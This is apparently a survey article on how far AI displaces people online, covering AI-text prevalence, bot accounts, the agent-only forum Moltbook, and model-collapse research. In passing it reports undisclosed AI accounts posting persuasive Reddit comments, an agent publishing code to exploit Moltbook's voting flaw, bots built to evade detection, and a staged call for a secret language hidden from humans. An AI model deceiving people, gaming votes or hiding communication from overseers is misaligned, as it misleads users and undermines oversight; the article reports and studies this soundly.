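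Such corrections work for large samples but can't show whether a person or an AI wrote a particular text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

Estimates for newly published pages are higher than those for all pages, because the web still contains many pages from before 2022. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new English-language pages by mid-2025. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that AI wrote nearly half of newly published English-language articles, and that this share stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The share among all pages can still rise while the share among new articles stays level, because people wrote more of the older pages.

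The estimates also depend heavily on what counts as AI text. Ahrefs, another marketing company, examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were purely AI-written. A florist who asks a chatbot to polish a description of her shop is still the source of what it says, but her page counts among those with some AI text. These estimates therefore measure how widely AI is used in writing better than how often it replaces people as the source of the content.

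### Whether people see that text

AI text is most common on websites that few other sites link to. In August 2026 it appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked group. Visokay and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the growth in AI text to the two least-linked groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. The most-linked group consists of a few hundred domains, such as WordPress.org and those of the Internet Archive and the European Union. AI text was also much rarer on government and university domains (about 6%) than on .com domains (29.5%).

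Someone who followed links at random would therefore see less AI text than the average suggests. The top group holds under 5% of the pages but about 30% of the PageRank, which can be read as the share of time that person would spend there. With these weights, at most about 21% of the pages they saw would contain AI text. Real readers don't choose links at random, and they spend much of their time in apps that Common Crawl doesn't copy.

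Other samples also suggest that AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online. Graphite found in 2025 that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. Both figures are more than a year old, and AI text has spread quickly since. AI text is also more common on English pages. In August 2026, it appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages but on 17% of pages with no English.

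### Accounts

Platforms publish much lower estimates of fake accounts. Meta put them at about 3% of Facebook's monthly active users in early 2025, which would be around 90 million accounts. Twitter, now X, said in 2022 that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show ads to. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol et al., 2017) had estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

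The two Twitter estimates don't necessarily conflict. Twitter left out accounts it already knew were automated, while Varol and colleagues looked for accounts that behaved like bots, some of which were harmless. A fake account isn't always a bot either, since a person may run it by hand. Platforms also have a reason to report low numbers, because advertisers pay to reach people. Outsiders now find these numbers harder to check, because X ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023.

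Even an accurate count of bot accounts would be a poor measure of their influence, because an account that posts a thousand times a day counts the same as one that only reads. Bots could be a tiny minority of accounts and still write much of what people read. Researchers at the University of Zurich used a handful of AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025, and users didn't learn of it until the forum's moderators told them.

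### Attention

Bots can inflate the number of views, but most websites depend on attention that only people can supply. Rijo reports that Prince explains this by saying "bots don't click on ads".

People haven't been spending less time online. In surveys collected by DataReportal, the average was about six and a half hours a day in early 2025. Cloudflare's review of that year found that internet traffic had grown by 19%, measured against a baseline that excludes bots. Neither figure is precise, since people are poor at recalling their screen time and traffic may have grown only because of more video. But both are evidence against the idea that people are leaving the internet to machines.

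In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that people spend only 15 minutes of each hour of online information searching on the open web. They attribute this to people asking AI for an answer instead of comparing several sites. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells site owners the means to charge AI crawlers, and the post doesn't explain how the time was measured. If the estimate is roughly right, people are still the audience for online information, but AI increasingly selects what they see.

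### Whether people are withdrawing as authors

Stack Overflow is the clearest case of people ceasing to write in public. Its users asked more than 200,000 questions a month at the peak in 2014, and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. ChatGPT explains only part of this decline. The number of questions had been falling slowly for years before its release, apart from a rise during the pandemic. Many beginners found the moderators harsh, and the site already had answers to most of the common questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attributed a drop to ChatGPT, but their estimate covers only the first six months after its release. The steep fall since then is hard to explain without AI, because programmers still have questions and now ask AI instead.

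Programmers who describe their problems to a chatbot still produce new information, but no longer in public. With fewer public questions, experts have fewer occasions to write answers. The public network loses both groups as sources, though each may be as well informed as before.

Wikipedia has lost readers, though the decline is much smaller. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's own articles, and younger people's preference for video platforms. Part of the decline may come from better counting. The foundation had noticed a surge of apparently human visits, a large number of them from Brazil, and found that many were bots built to avoid detection. If similar bots were counted as human in 2024, the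 true fall in human readers would be smaller.

Meanwhile, bots were reading more of Wikipedia. In April 2025 the foundation said its baseline traffic had grown by 50% since January 2024, and that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. Bots request pages that few people visit, which cost more to serve because the foundation can't send them from a nearby copy.

AI summaries in search results probably keep some people from visiting the pages that supplied the information. The Pew Research Center (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a source within the summary in 1% of the searches that showed one.

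Pew compared different searches, though, so the summary may not have caused the whole difference. Google shows summaries more often for full questions, and someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not need a website even without a summary. Google disputed the study's method and said its total clicks to websites had stayed relatively stable. A fairer test would use the same searches and randomly assign who sees a summary.

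Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the categories that bots crawl most. That figure is for the worst cases, so the average fall must be smaller, and readers may also have left for video or social media. Whatever the cause, a site that loses readers loses advertising income and will eventually pay fewer writers.

Only the Stack Overflow figure counts contributions. The others count readers, and writers, especially unpaid ones, may keep writing long after their audience starts to shrink. So the evidence that people are withdrawing as authors is strong for programming questions but mostly indirect elsewhere.

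### The dead Internet theory

The worry that bots might outnumber people online is older than chatbots. In 2013, so many of YouTube's views came from bots that some employees feared the company's fraud-detection software might start treating bots as real viewers and people as fake ones, which they called "the Inversion". The journalist Max Read described this in a 2018 New York magazine article about how much of the internet was fake.

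In January 2021 a user called IlluminatiPirate posted a long text titled "Dead Internet Theory" on a small forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, drawing on earlier discussions elsewhere. The user claimed that the internet had died in 2016 or 2017 and now consisted mostly of bots and recycled material. The user alleged that the United States government and large companies were behind this and used AI to manipulate the population. Later that year The Atlantic introduced the theory to a wide readership. It treated the theory as absurd but noted that the internet did often feel that way.

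The observation has held up, as repetitive posts, fake engagement and machine-written pages have become common. In September 2025 Sam Altman wrote that there now seemed to be many accounts run by language models on Twitter. After Prince's announcement in June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) said the news added support to the theory. But the article described the 57.4% Cloudflare then showed as the share of "agentic bots" in all web traffic, when it was the share of all bots in requests for HTML pages. A search engine's crawler that copies a human-written recipe raises that share without reducing human activity on the internet.

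These numbers don't support the conspiracy claim. Its date of 2016 is too early, because no publicly available program could write convincing pages then. Visokay and colleagues can't test that date, since they assume that pages from before 2022 are nearly all human. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-2, the first model to attract wide attention for its fluent prose, until 2019. The bots' behaviour also looks more like competition than a plan. They belong to rival companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and websites increasingly turn them away. According to TechnologyChecker, 37% of crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026 ended in an error code of the kind that sites use to refuse access, up from 14% a year earlier. Cheap text, advertising income and the demand for training data are enough to explain what users see.

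### Dilution, and how to detect more than that

Of the four degrees of displacement, the data show dilution. It is far along in requests, substantial and growing in text, and poorly measured in accounts. None of the figures shows exclusion, since almost anyone can still publish a page, and people are plainly not absent. There are signs of marginalisation in some places. For example, a programmer who writes an excellent public answer today has far fewer readers than they would have had in 2014.

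The share of people's attention that goes to material that originated with a person would be a more useful measure of marginalisation than better counts of requests or pages. Those counts don't measure what people take in or act on, so they can't show whether marginalisation has gone further. Researchers could ask several thousand volunteers to record what they see across websites, apps and chatbots, then trace a sample of it to its source. The tracing would be laborious, because they would need to treat a chatbot's answer as partly human if it passes on something a person found out.

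An experiment applying Polanyi's test to a single site could show whether human contributions change anything, which measuring attention would not. A restaurant guide, for example, could hide every human diner's review from a random half of its users, leaving them only what machines had compiled from menus, receipts and waiting times. If both halves booked the same restaurants and were equally happy with their dinners, the human reviewers would already be marginal.

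## What AI agents do on networks of their own

AI-only networks, where only AI agents may post, reply or decide, give some idea of what a network would be like if the people left. Counts of traffic and text can't show this, because people and machines share most of the internet. The largest AI-only network is Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026 and, like Reddit, has posts, threaded comments, votes and topic communities. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), and screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete soon spread around the world.

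Researchers have since collected millions of Moltbook posts and mostly agree that the agents write a great deal but affect one another very little. It is harder to tell whether this comes from the models, the way the site works, or the agents' owners.

### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that works in the background on its owner's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks there. The owner starts the process of joining by sending the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's website. The agent registers itself with a single request, and the owner then confirms by email and with a post on X that the agent is theirs.

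After that, a timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the default interval as 30 minutes, while other studies mention four hours or more. At each heartbeat the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It looks at the feed, may vote, comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. An agent therefore posts because its timer has gone off, whether or not anything has happened.

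An OpenClaw agent keeps little from its visits to the forum. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected OpenClaw and found that whatever an agent reads on the forum enters its context window, the text a model can draw on while it generates a reply. OpenClaw discards that text after the visit. The agent keeps only what it writes into its memory files, and it doesn't automatically save what it reads. It may therefore not recognize an agent it argued with the day before.

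Owners control their agents mainly through text files that OpenClaw loads every time the agent acts. SOUL.md sets out the agent's character and opinions, and other files hold its name, memories and routine tasks. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners in practice determine what their agents believe, how they communicate and which topics they take up, though some leave them a lot of freedom. An owner can also order a particular post at any time. Some agents' profiles show the owner's influence. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that 8.3% of profiles mention "my human", "my owner" or "my creator", and that 6.8% of agents' names refer to the owner's Twitter handle.

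### Who runs Moltbook and how busy it is

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr founded Moltbook, and an AI assistant wrote almost all of its code. Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying the site (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The founders joined Meta's AI laboratory. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Meta as expecting new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. This fits the argument that networks run because somebody wants something from them.

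At the time of the sale, Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and nearly 19,000 communities, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Far fewer agents have ever been active. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, last revised in October 2026, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

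Much of this dates from Moltbook's first weeks. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) counted 2.1 million posts up to 16 March, and *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.0 million up to 15 June. The collections may have missed different posts, but together they suggest that weekly posting fell by about three-quarters after mid-March, though the network stayed active after its fame faded.

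### A religion within days

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in the first nine days. Zhang and colleagues searched these texts for words linked to ten social phenomena and found nearly 100,000 mentions of governance, about as many of the economy and nearly 20,000 of religion. The agents set up 50 religious communities. The best known, Crustafarianism, has five tenets, a lobster god named Lorb and a doctrine that treats consciousness as a kind of moulting.

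This is weaker evidence of a society than it sounds. Crustafarianism had 51 subscribers, fewer than one agent in 500. A keyword search can't distinguish an agent that proposes a rule for its community from one that comments on an election, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overcount or undercount. The same method found 21 times as many pro-human posts as anti-human ones, so the manifestos in the screenshots were not typical.

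Zhang and colleagues also found that only 4.1% of 148,273 pairs of agents were reciprocal, meaning that each agent had replied to the other. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who followed Moltbook for 40 days, found a rate of 3.3% and cite rates of 22% to 60% for human platforms. They also found that 91.4% of agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. On Reddit, the original poster takes part in roughly 30% to 40% of threads.

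In the nine-day data, 88.8% of comments replied to the post rather than to another comment, and no thread went deeper than four levels. The agents could write the tenets of a religion in an afternoon, but they hardly ever had the kind of exchange in which one believer persuades another. Nearly half of the communities became inactive within an hour of their creation.

### A comparison with Reddit

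Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same name over the same two weeks. The communities were consciousness, philosophy, trading, technology and "offmychest", which is for confessions and complaints. The comparison covers 73,899 posts and comments by 5,042 agents on Moltbook and 189,838 by 81,083 users on Reddit.

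They measured inequality of participation with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for incomes. For *n* authors, where author *i* has written *x*ᵢ texts and the average is *m*, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*).

Writing was more concentrated among a few accounts on Moltbook than on Reddit, with Gini coefficients of 0.84 and 0.47. The coefficient is 0 if everyone writes equally often and approaches 1 if a single author in a large group writes everything. In a forum of ten accounts where nine post once and the tenth posts 91 times, it is 0.81. The most active 1% of agents on Moltbook wrote 47.7% of the texts, compared with 13.5% for the most active 1% of Reddit users. One agent wrote 4,219 texts in two weeks, nearly 20 times as many as the busiest Reddit user.

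Some of that gap may come from the size and age of the communities. Reddit's consciousness community had a coefficient of 0.70, not far below the 0.77 to 0.82 of individual Moltbook communities. But the lack of effort involved in posting must matter too, since agents can write all night without needing sleep.

A third of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. This overlap explains most of the apparent similarity between Moltbook's communities. When Goyal and colleagues looked only at agents that posted in only one community, the communities were at least as distinct as Reddit's, and individual agents were easier to tell apart than individual people. Words that express emotion were 44% rarer in the agents' posts than in people's, and words that express anger were 77% rarer. The difference was largest in "offmychest", where people go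 to vent.

### Whether agents influence one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, a study led from the University of Maryland, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used posts up to 8 February to test whether Moltbook changes its members, as one would expect a network to do. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and checked whether agents' later posts became closer in meaning to what other agents liked or wrote.

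For votes, they took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then measured how far the agent's average position moved in its next ten posts. If *d* is the distance between two average positions, the agent's net progress is

NP = [*d*(next, low) − *d*(now, low)] − [*d*(next, high) − *d*(now, high)].

A positive value means the agent moved towards its popular posts or away from its unpopular ones. The average value was zero, and the results looked the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores.

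After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were also no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20 had been, allowing for what everyone was discussing that day. The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

On this evidence Moltbook fails Polanyi's test. Like his pea shellers, the agents would have produced much the same in separate rooms.

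*The Moltbook Files* (2026) refers to contrary research in which agents did shift towards the kind of content that earned upvotes. Votes are weak evidence either way, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received none. The Maryland data also cover less than two weeks, which may be too short for slow changes to appear.

Agents did change over a longer period. Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 regularly active agents for nearly five months and measured each week how much an agent's posts differed from one another and from the most similar posts by other agents. The agents gradually repeated themselves more and grew slightly more alike, as models also do when they repeatedly rework one another's text. However, agents that run on a few similar models and read the same feed could converge without influencing one another.

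### What an agent has in front of it

Dube and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for what some early studies described as agents teaching one another on Moltbook. They draw on 361,605 posts, 2.8 million comments and the settings of one typical agent. Before this agent reads any post, its context window holds about 25,300 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Most are OpenClaw's general instructions and descriptions of the agent's tools. The rest includes its personality files and Moltbook's checklist. A typical 200-token post makes up less than 0.8% of the total.

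Suppose one agent posts a tip about backing up memory files. Another praises it and adds a variation, and others see both posts in the feed and write their own. Each agent has only responded to the text in its context window and may retain nothing of the tip an hour later, though to an observer the idea would appear to be spreading. Dube and colleagues call this "short-horizon contextual conditioning" and reserve the word "learning" for a lasting change in an agent caused by what another agent wrote.

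The 0.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short passage can determine a whole answer. A chatbot with thousands of words of background instructions, for example, still answers the ten-word question at the end. The loss of memory is the stronger part of the argument, since text that the agent no longer has can't affect its next post. But an agent can choose to save a note, and Dube and colleagues don't rule out that some of the more substantial comments reflect real learning. Moltbook's feed also preserves ideas that most individual agents lose.

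The files also explain much of what the agents discuss. SOUL.md contains the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory", and a model that has learned from human writing about amnesia and death will readily continue it with worries about its own existence. Topics in which agents discuss themselves made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts.

### Gossip and disagreement

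Gossip tells people whom to trust, so a society of agents might need it too. Hua and colleagues defined gossip as talk that judges someone who isn't in the conversation. They compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese forum, rather than with Reddit, because Moltbook copies Reddit. A language model classified 1,500 random posts from each forum, and human annotators checked a sample.

Gossip appeared in 35.4% of the PTT posts and 2.5% of the Moltbook posts. But more than half of the Moltbook sample was automated posts about cryptocurrency tokens, and much of the gossip on PTT was about celebrities and politicians. Without the token posts and the human celebrities, the rates were 13.8% on PTT and 5.3% on Moltbook. About 65% of the agents' gossip was about other agents, and 22% was about their owners.

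When agents judged one another, they most often supported the judgement with a quotation, log or other document (36.8% of cases), whereas people most often relied on what they had seen themselves (49.2%). Much of this difference probably comes from the subject matter. Almost all the comparable human gossip came from a board about relationships, where the evidence is how a partner behaved, while agents talk about other agents' posts, which they can quote.

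The more important difference is that agents disagree less. Among threads with usable replies, somebody challenged the original judgement in 65.1% of human threads but only 21.3% of agent threads. When an early reply agreed with the judgement, nobody objected afterwards in 83.6% of agent threads, compared with 44.7% of human ones. After Hua and colleagues corrected for the language model's mistakes in classifying replies, challenges were still between 1.5 and 3.6 times as common in human threads. A false accusation would therefore be more likely to go unchallenged on Moltbook. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that Moltbook comments were less toxic than human ones and, at 68 words on average, twice as long.

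### How much of it was people

People could post on Moltbook, although its rules forbade it. According to Ning Li, the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that some did so to stage famous moments, including a post in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language that humans couldn't read.

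The scores were unreliable too. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the data, and one agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts named SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. Ning Li identifies these three accounts and a fourth as a bot farm that wrote 32% of the comments in his data, nearly all on 5 February.

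Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people steered. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at even intervals, while an owner's orders should break the pattern. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours scores about 1.4. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1) and the rest as unclear.

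This method probably undercounts autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its expected score is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts half the time with no human intervention would score about 0.71 and count as unclear. Security problems also took Moltbook offline for 44 hours at the start of February. One 44-hour gap and ten four-hour gaps give a score of about 1.5, so the outage could make an agent that posts every four hours look human unless the calculation excludes it.

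Ning Li uses the outage to check the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. He reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular rhythms, as if attentive owners had returned first. But he also reports an unusually high share of agents with regular rhythms in the first days after the restart, which he attributes to heartbeat-driven agents that didn't need reconnecting. These explanations contradict each other, so the exact percentages are in doubt.

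He also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. Crustafarianism, talk of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with irregular accounts. Moltbook's own instructions suggested the phrase "my human". None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only 15.3% of agents were classed that way, so if each theme had started with a random agent, this would still happen more than a third of the time. The staged posts are better evidence of human authorship than the timing.

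Human steering explains the famous posts better than it explains the network's overall structure. About 86% of first contacts between agents came from new posts in the feed, and the figure was almost the same after the restart, when many owners had to start again. Dube and colleagues found empty comments across the whole population, not only among the busiest accounts. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow some of the same statistical patterns as on human forums. Thousands of owners who never met could hardly have arranged these patterns. But the owners mostly used the same program and the same checklist, so a few human designers may still be responsible for a structure that the owners didn't plan.

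Owners also influence their agents' posts in less deceptive ways. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that agents whose posts stayed varied had owners who cared about novelty. These owners gave their agents material from their own lives and interests, and replaced it when the agents began to repeat themselves. Intervening more often did not by itself keep posts varied. Where more of these agents were present, other agents' posts were also more varied. Owners were not assigned to agents at random, so they may not have caused all of these differences, but the findings suggest that people still act as sources on a network whose rules exclude them.

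### Experiments in which agents reach agreement

Agents have coordinated better in experiments that gave them a memory and a reason to agree. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues placed 25 characters in a simulated town and had a language model decide what each one did. Every character kept a record of its experiences and retrieved the relevant ones before acting. The researchers gave one character the idea for a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on the invitation, and several arrived at the right place and time. People had also written the characters, and the model is long out of date, but news of the party spread only because the characters could remember it.

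Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested agreement more strictly in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in *Science Advances*, by having agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents separately chose a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own recent rounds but no information about the rest of the population. After enough rounds with changing partners, nearly all the agents used the same name, although none had proposed a rule.

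An agent that has succeeded with one name tends to use it again, which makes its next partner more likely to succeed with that name too. A small early lead grows into a convention this way. Populations could come to favour particular names even when single agents had shown no preference, so testing one agent would not have revealed the bias. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention.

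The experiment shows that language models can form shared conventions without people. It doesn't show that agents could agree on a sensible law, because a name in this game is neither true nor false and agents give up nothing by agreeing on one. Moltbook's agents lack both conditions that made these conventions possible, since they rarely remember whom they have met and gain nothing by agreeing.

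### Design, training and better agents

Moltbook's designers have run something close to an experiment on how design affects agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes in the first 40 days and compared them with what the agents did. Posting limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist. When the designers rewrote the checklist on 1 March, posts per day halved.

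| Feature of Moltbook | Likeliest main source | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seldom return to a conversation | Checklist and discarded memory | Saving what agents read, and a step for answering replies |
| A few agents write most of the text | Cheap posting and owners' settings | A limit for each owner |
| Frequent talk of consciousness and forgetting | Human text in training, prompted by the identity files | Different identity files |
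| Few objections to what others write | Probably training, reinforced by instructions to be welcoming | Tasks in which mistakes are costly |
| Less variety over time | Probably the models | New material from owners or from outside |

It is hard to separate the effects of training and forum design on how much agents disagree. Companies commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which may favour agreeable replies, and Moltbook's instructions also ask agents to greet others warmly. Running the same models on a forum with instructions to look for errors would help to show which matters more.

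Better memory and better reasons to take part might change agents' behavior more than better models alone. An agent that forgets every conversation can't keep a promise or hold a grudge, however capable it is. A Moltbook agent also has little to lose if what it writes is wrong. By contrast, an agent that buys supplies for a business could save money by remembering which seller had cheated it and by warning others or asking them for advice. It might then gossip, return to old partners and challenge false claims for practical reasons rather than out of friendship.

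Dube and colleagues predict that agents would learn from one another if OpenClaw saved what they read. Researchers could easily test this on a new forum by giving a random half of the agents a lasting memory and repeating the Maryland measurements after a few months. If only the agents with memory moved towards the posts they had discussed, Moltbook's emptiness would be largely a result of its design. If neither group moved, the more likely cause would be the models themselves or the lack of anything at stake.

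## Whether a network can stay accurate and inventive without people

The agents on Moltbook run on models trained on human writing, and some owners still give their agents material. If people left a network altogether, later models would have to learn from text that earlier models wrote. If this made the models worse, anyone who wanted the network to work would have to keep people as sources.

Early experiments suggested that models trained on the output of earlier models decay within a few generations. Later work found that such models can stay accurate if they keep the original data or get corrections from outside the network. In mathematics a program can now supply those corrections, but in laboratory science, news and matters of taste they still come mostly from people.

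### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave the first full account of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Rare things disappear from the output first. Later the output becomes nearly uniform and barely resembles the original data.

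The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate a continuation of each, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on for nine generations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. Lower scores are better. The model trained on real articles scored 34, and training on generated text alone made the score 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

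Repetition did not fully explain the decline. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled. But when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. The models generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which removes some variety even before retraining.

### The simplest case

A normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well, is enough to show why variety disappears. Suppose the true heights have mean μ and variance σ². A very simple "model" measures *n* people, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and fits a bell curve to them. The maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the curve that makes these measurements most probable, has the sample average *x̄* as its mean and the following variance:

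*s*² = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

This variance is slightly too small on average, because *x̄* comes from the same sample and so lies closer to the measurements than μ does. The exact relation is

Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)².

The first term on the right averages *n*σ². The average of *n* heights has variance σ²/*n*, so the second term averages σ². Dividing the difference by *n* gives

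E[*s*²] = (1 − 1/*n*)σ².

If the next model draws *n* artificial heights from this curve and fits its own curve to them, the expected variance shrinks by the same factor again. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏσ². With *n* = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A few runs that keep much more variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

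Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The variance still shrinks over time because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

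However, collapse can be very slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*. With a million heights per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. They also studied how words are lost from a model that records only how often each word occurs. By their formula, a word that appeared once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, while one that appeared twenty times has a 97% chance. A large dataset therefore protects common knowledge well, but a rare disease or the history of a small village may appear only a few times in any dataset.

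### Keeping the old data

These calculations assume that each generation throws away everything earlier generations learned from. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, consider this unrealistic, because new text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They compared the two cases in a linear model, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise of variance σ². Each round adds *T* examples. The error after the first round, which uses only real data, is

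*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If new data replace the old, the error after *k* rounds is *kE*₁, so it grows without limit. If the data accumulate, it is

*E*ₖ = *E*₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) < (π²/6)*E*₁ ≈ 1.64*E*₁.

After ten rounds, the error has grown tenfold in the first case and by about 55% in the second. It grows more slowly in the second case because the batch from round *k* is only 1/*k* of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/*k* as far and adds 1/*k*² to the squared error.

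The proof assumes that the true relation is linear, that the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every round, and that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Each round reuses the same inputs with newly generated answers and has at least *d* + 2 examples. The original real data are never removed from the collection.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested the idea on more complicated models. Language models with up to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, then generated new ones to train their successors. Their error rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this experiment started without human text. Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, but it only slowed the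 decline for one that generates pictures of faces. The faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

Accumulation can also fail completely. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) constructed cases in which maximum-likelihood fitting works well on real data but collapses rapidly as synthetic data accumulates. These cases are artificial, but they rule out any general guarantee that accumulation prevents collapse.

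For the bell curve, keeping old data can preserve nearly all of the variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if the first batch contains *n* real measurements and nobody discards any data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*n* times the true value. With *n* = 100, at least 98% remains however many rounds follow, compared with 37% after 100 rounds if each new batch replaces the last.

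But without new real data, the models never learn more than the first batch contained. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that, in a model of categories such as words, estimates only get worse over successive rounds unless fresh information arrives from the true distribution. The mathematics also assumes that the truth stays the same. A network that kept every restaurant review written before 2027 could describe the restaurants of 2026 accurately forever, but it would have no information about a chef who started later.

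### How much fresh information is enough

Turgeman and Tirer also studied what happens when some new real data arrive in every round, mixed with generated data that nobody has labelled. The estimates converge on the truth exactly when

Σₜ *r*ₜ*w*ₜ = ∞,

where *r*ₜ is the real share of the batch added in round *t* and *w*ₜ is that batch's share of all the data so far. If all batches are the same size, *w*ₜ is roughly 1/*t*. Even 1% of real data per batch is then enough, because the sum of 0.01/*t* grows without limit. If the real share itself falls as 1/*t*, the sum of 1/*t*² is finite and the estimates never reach the truth.

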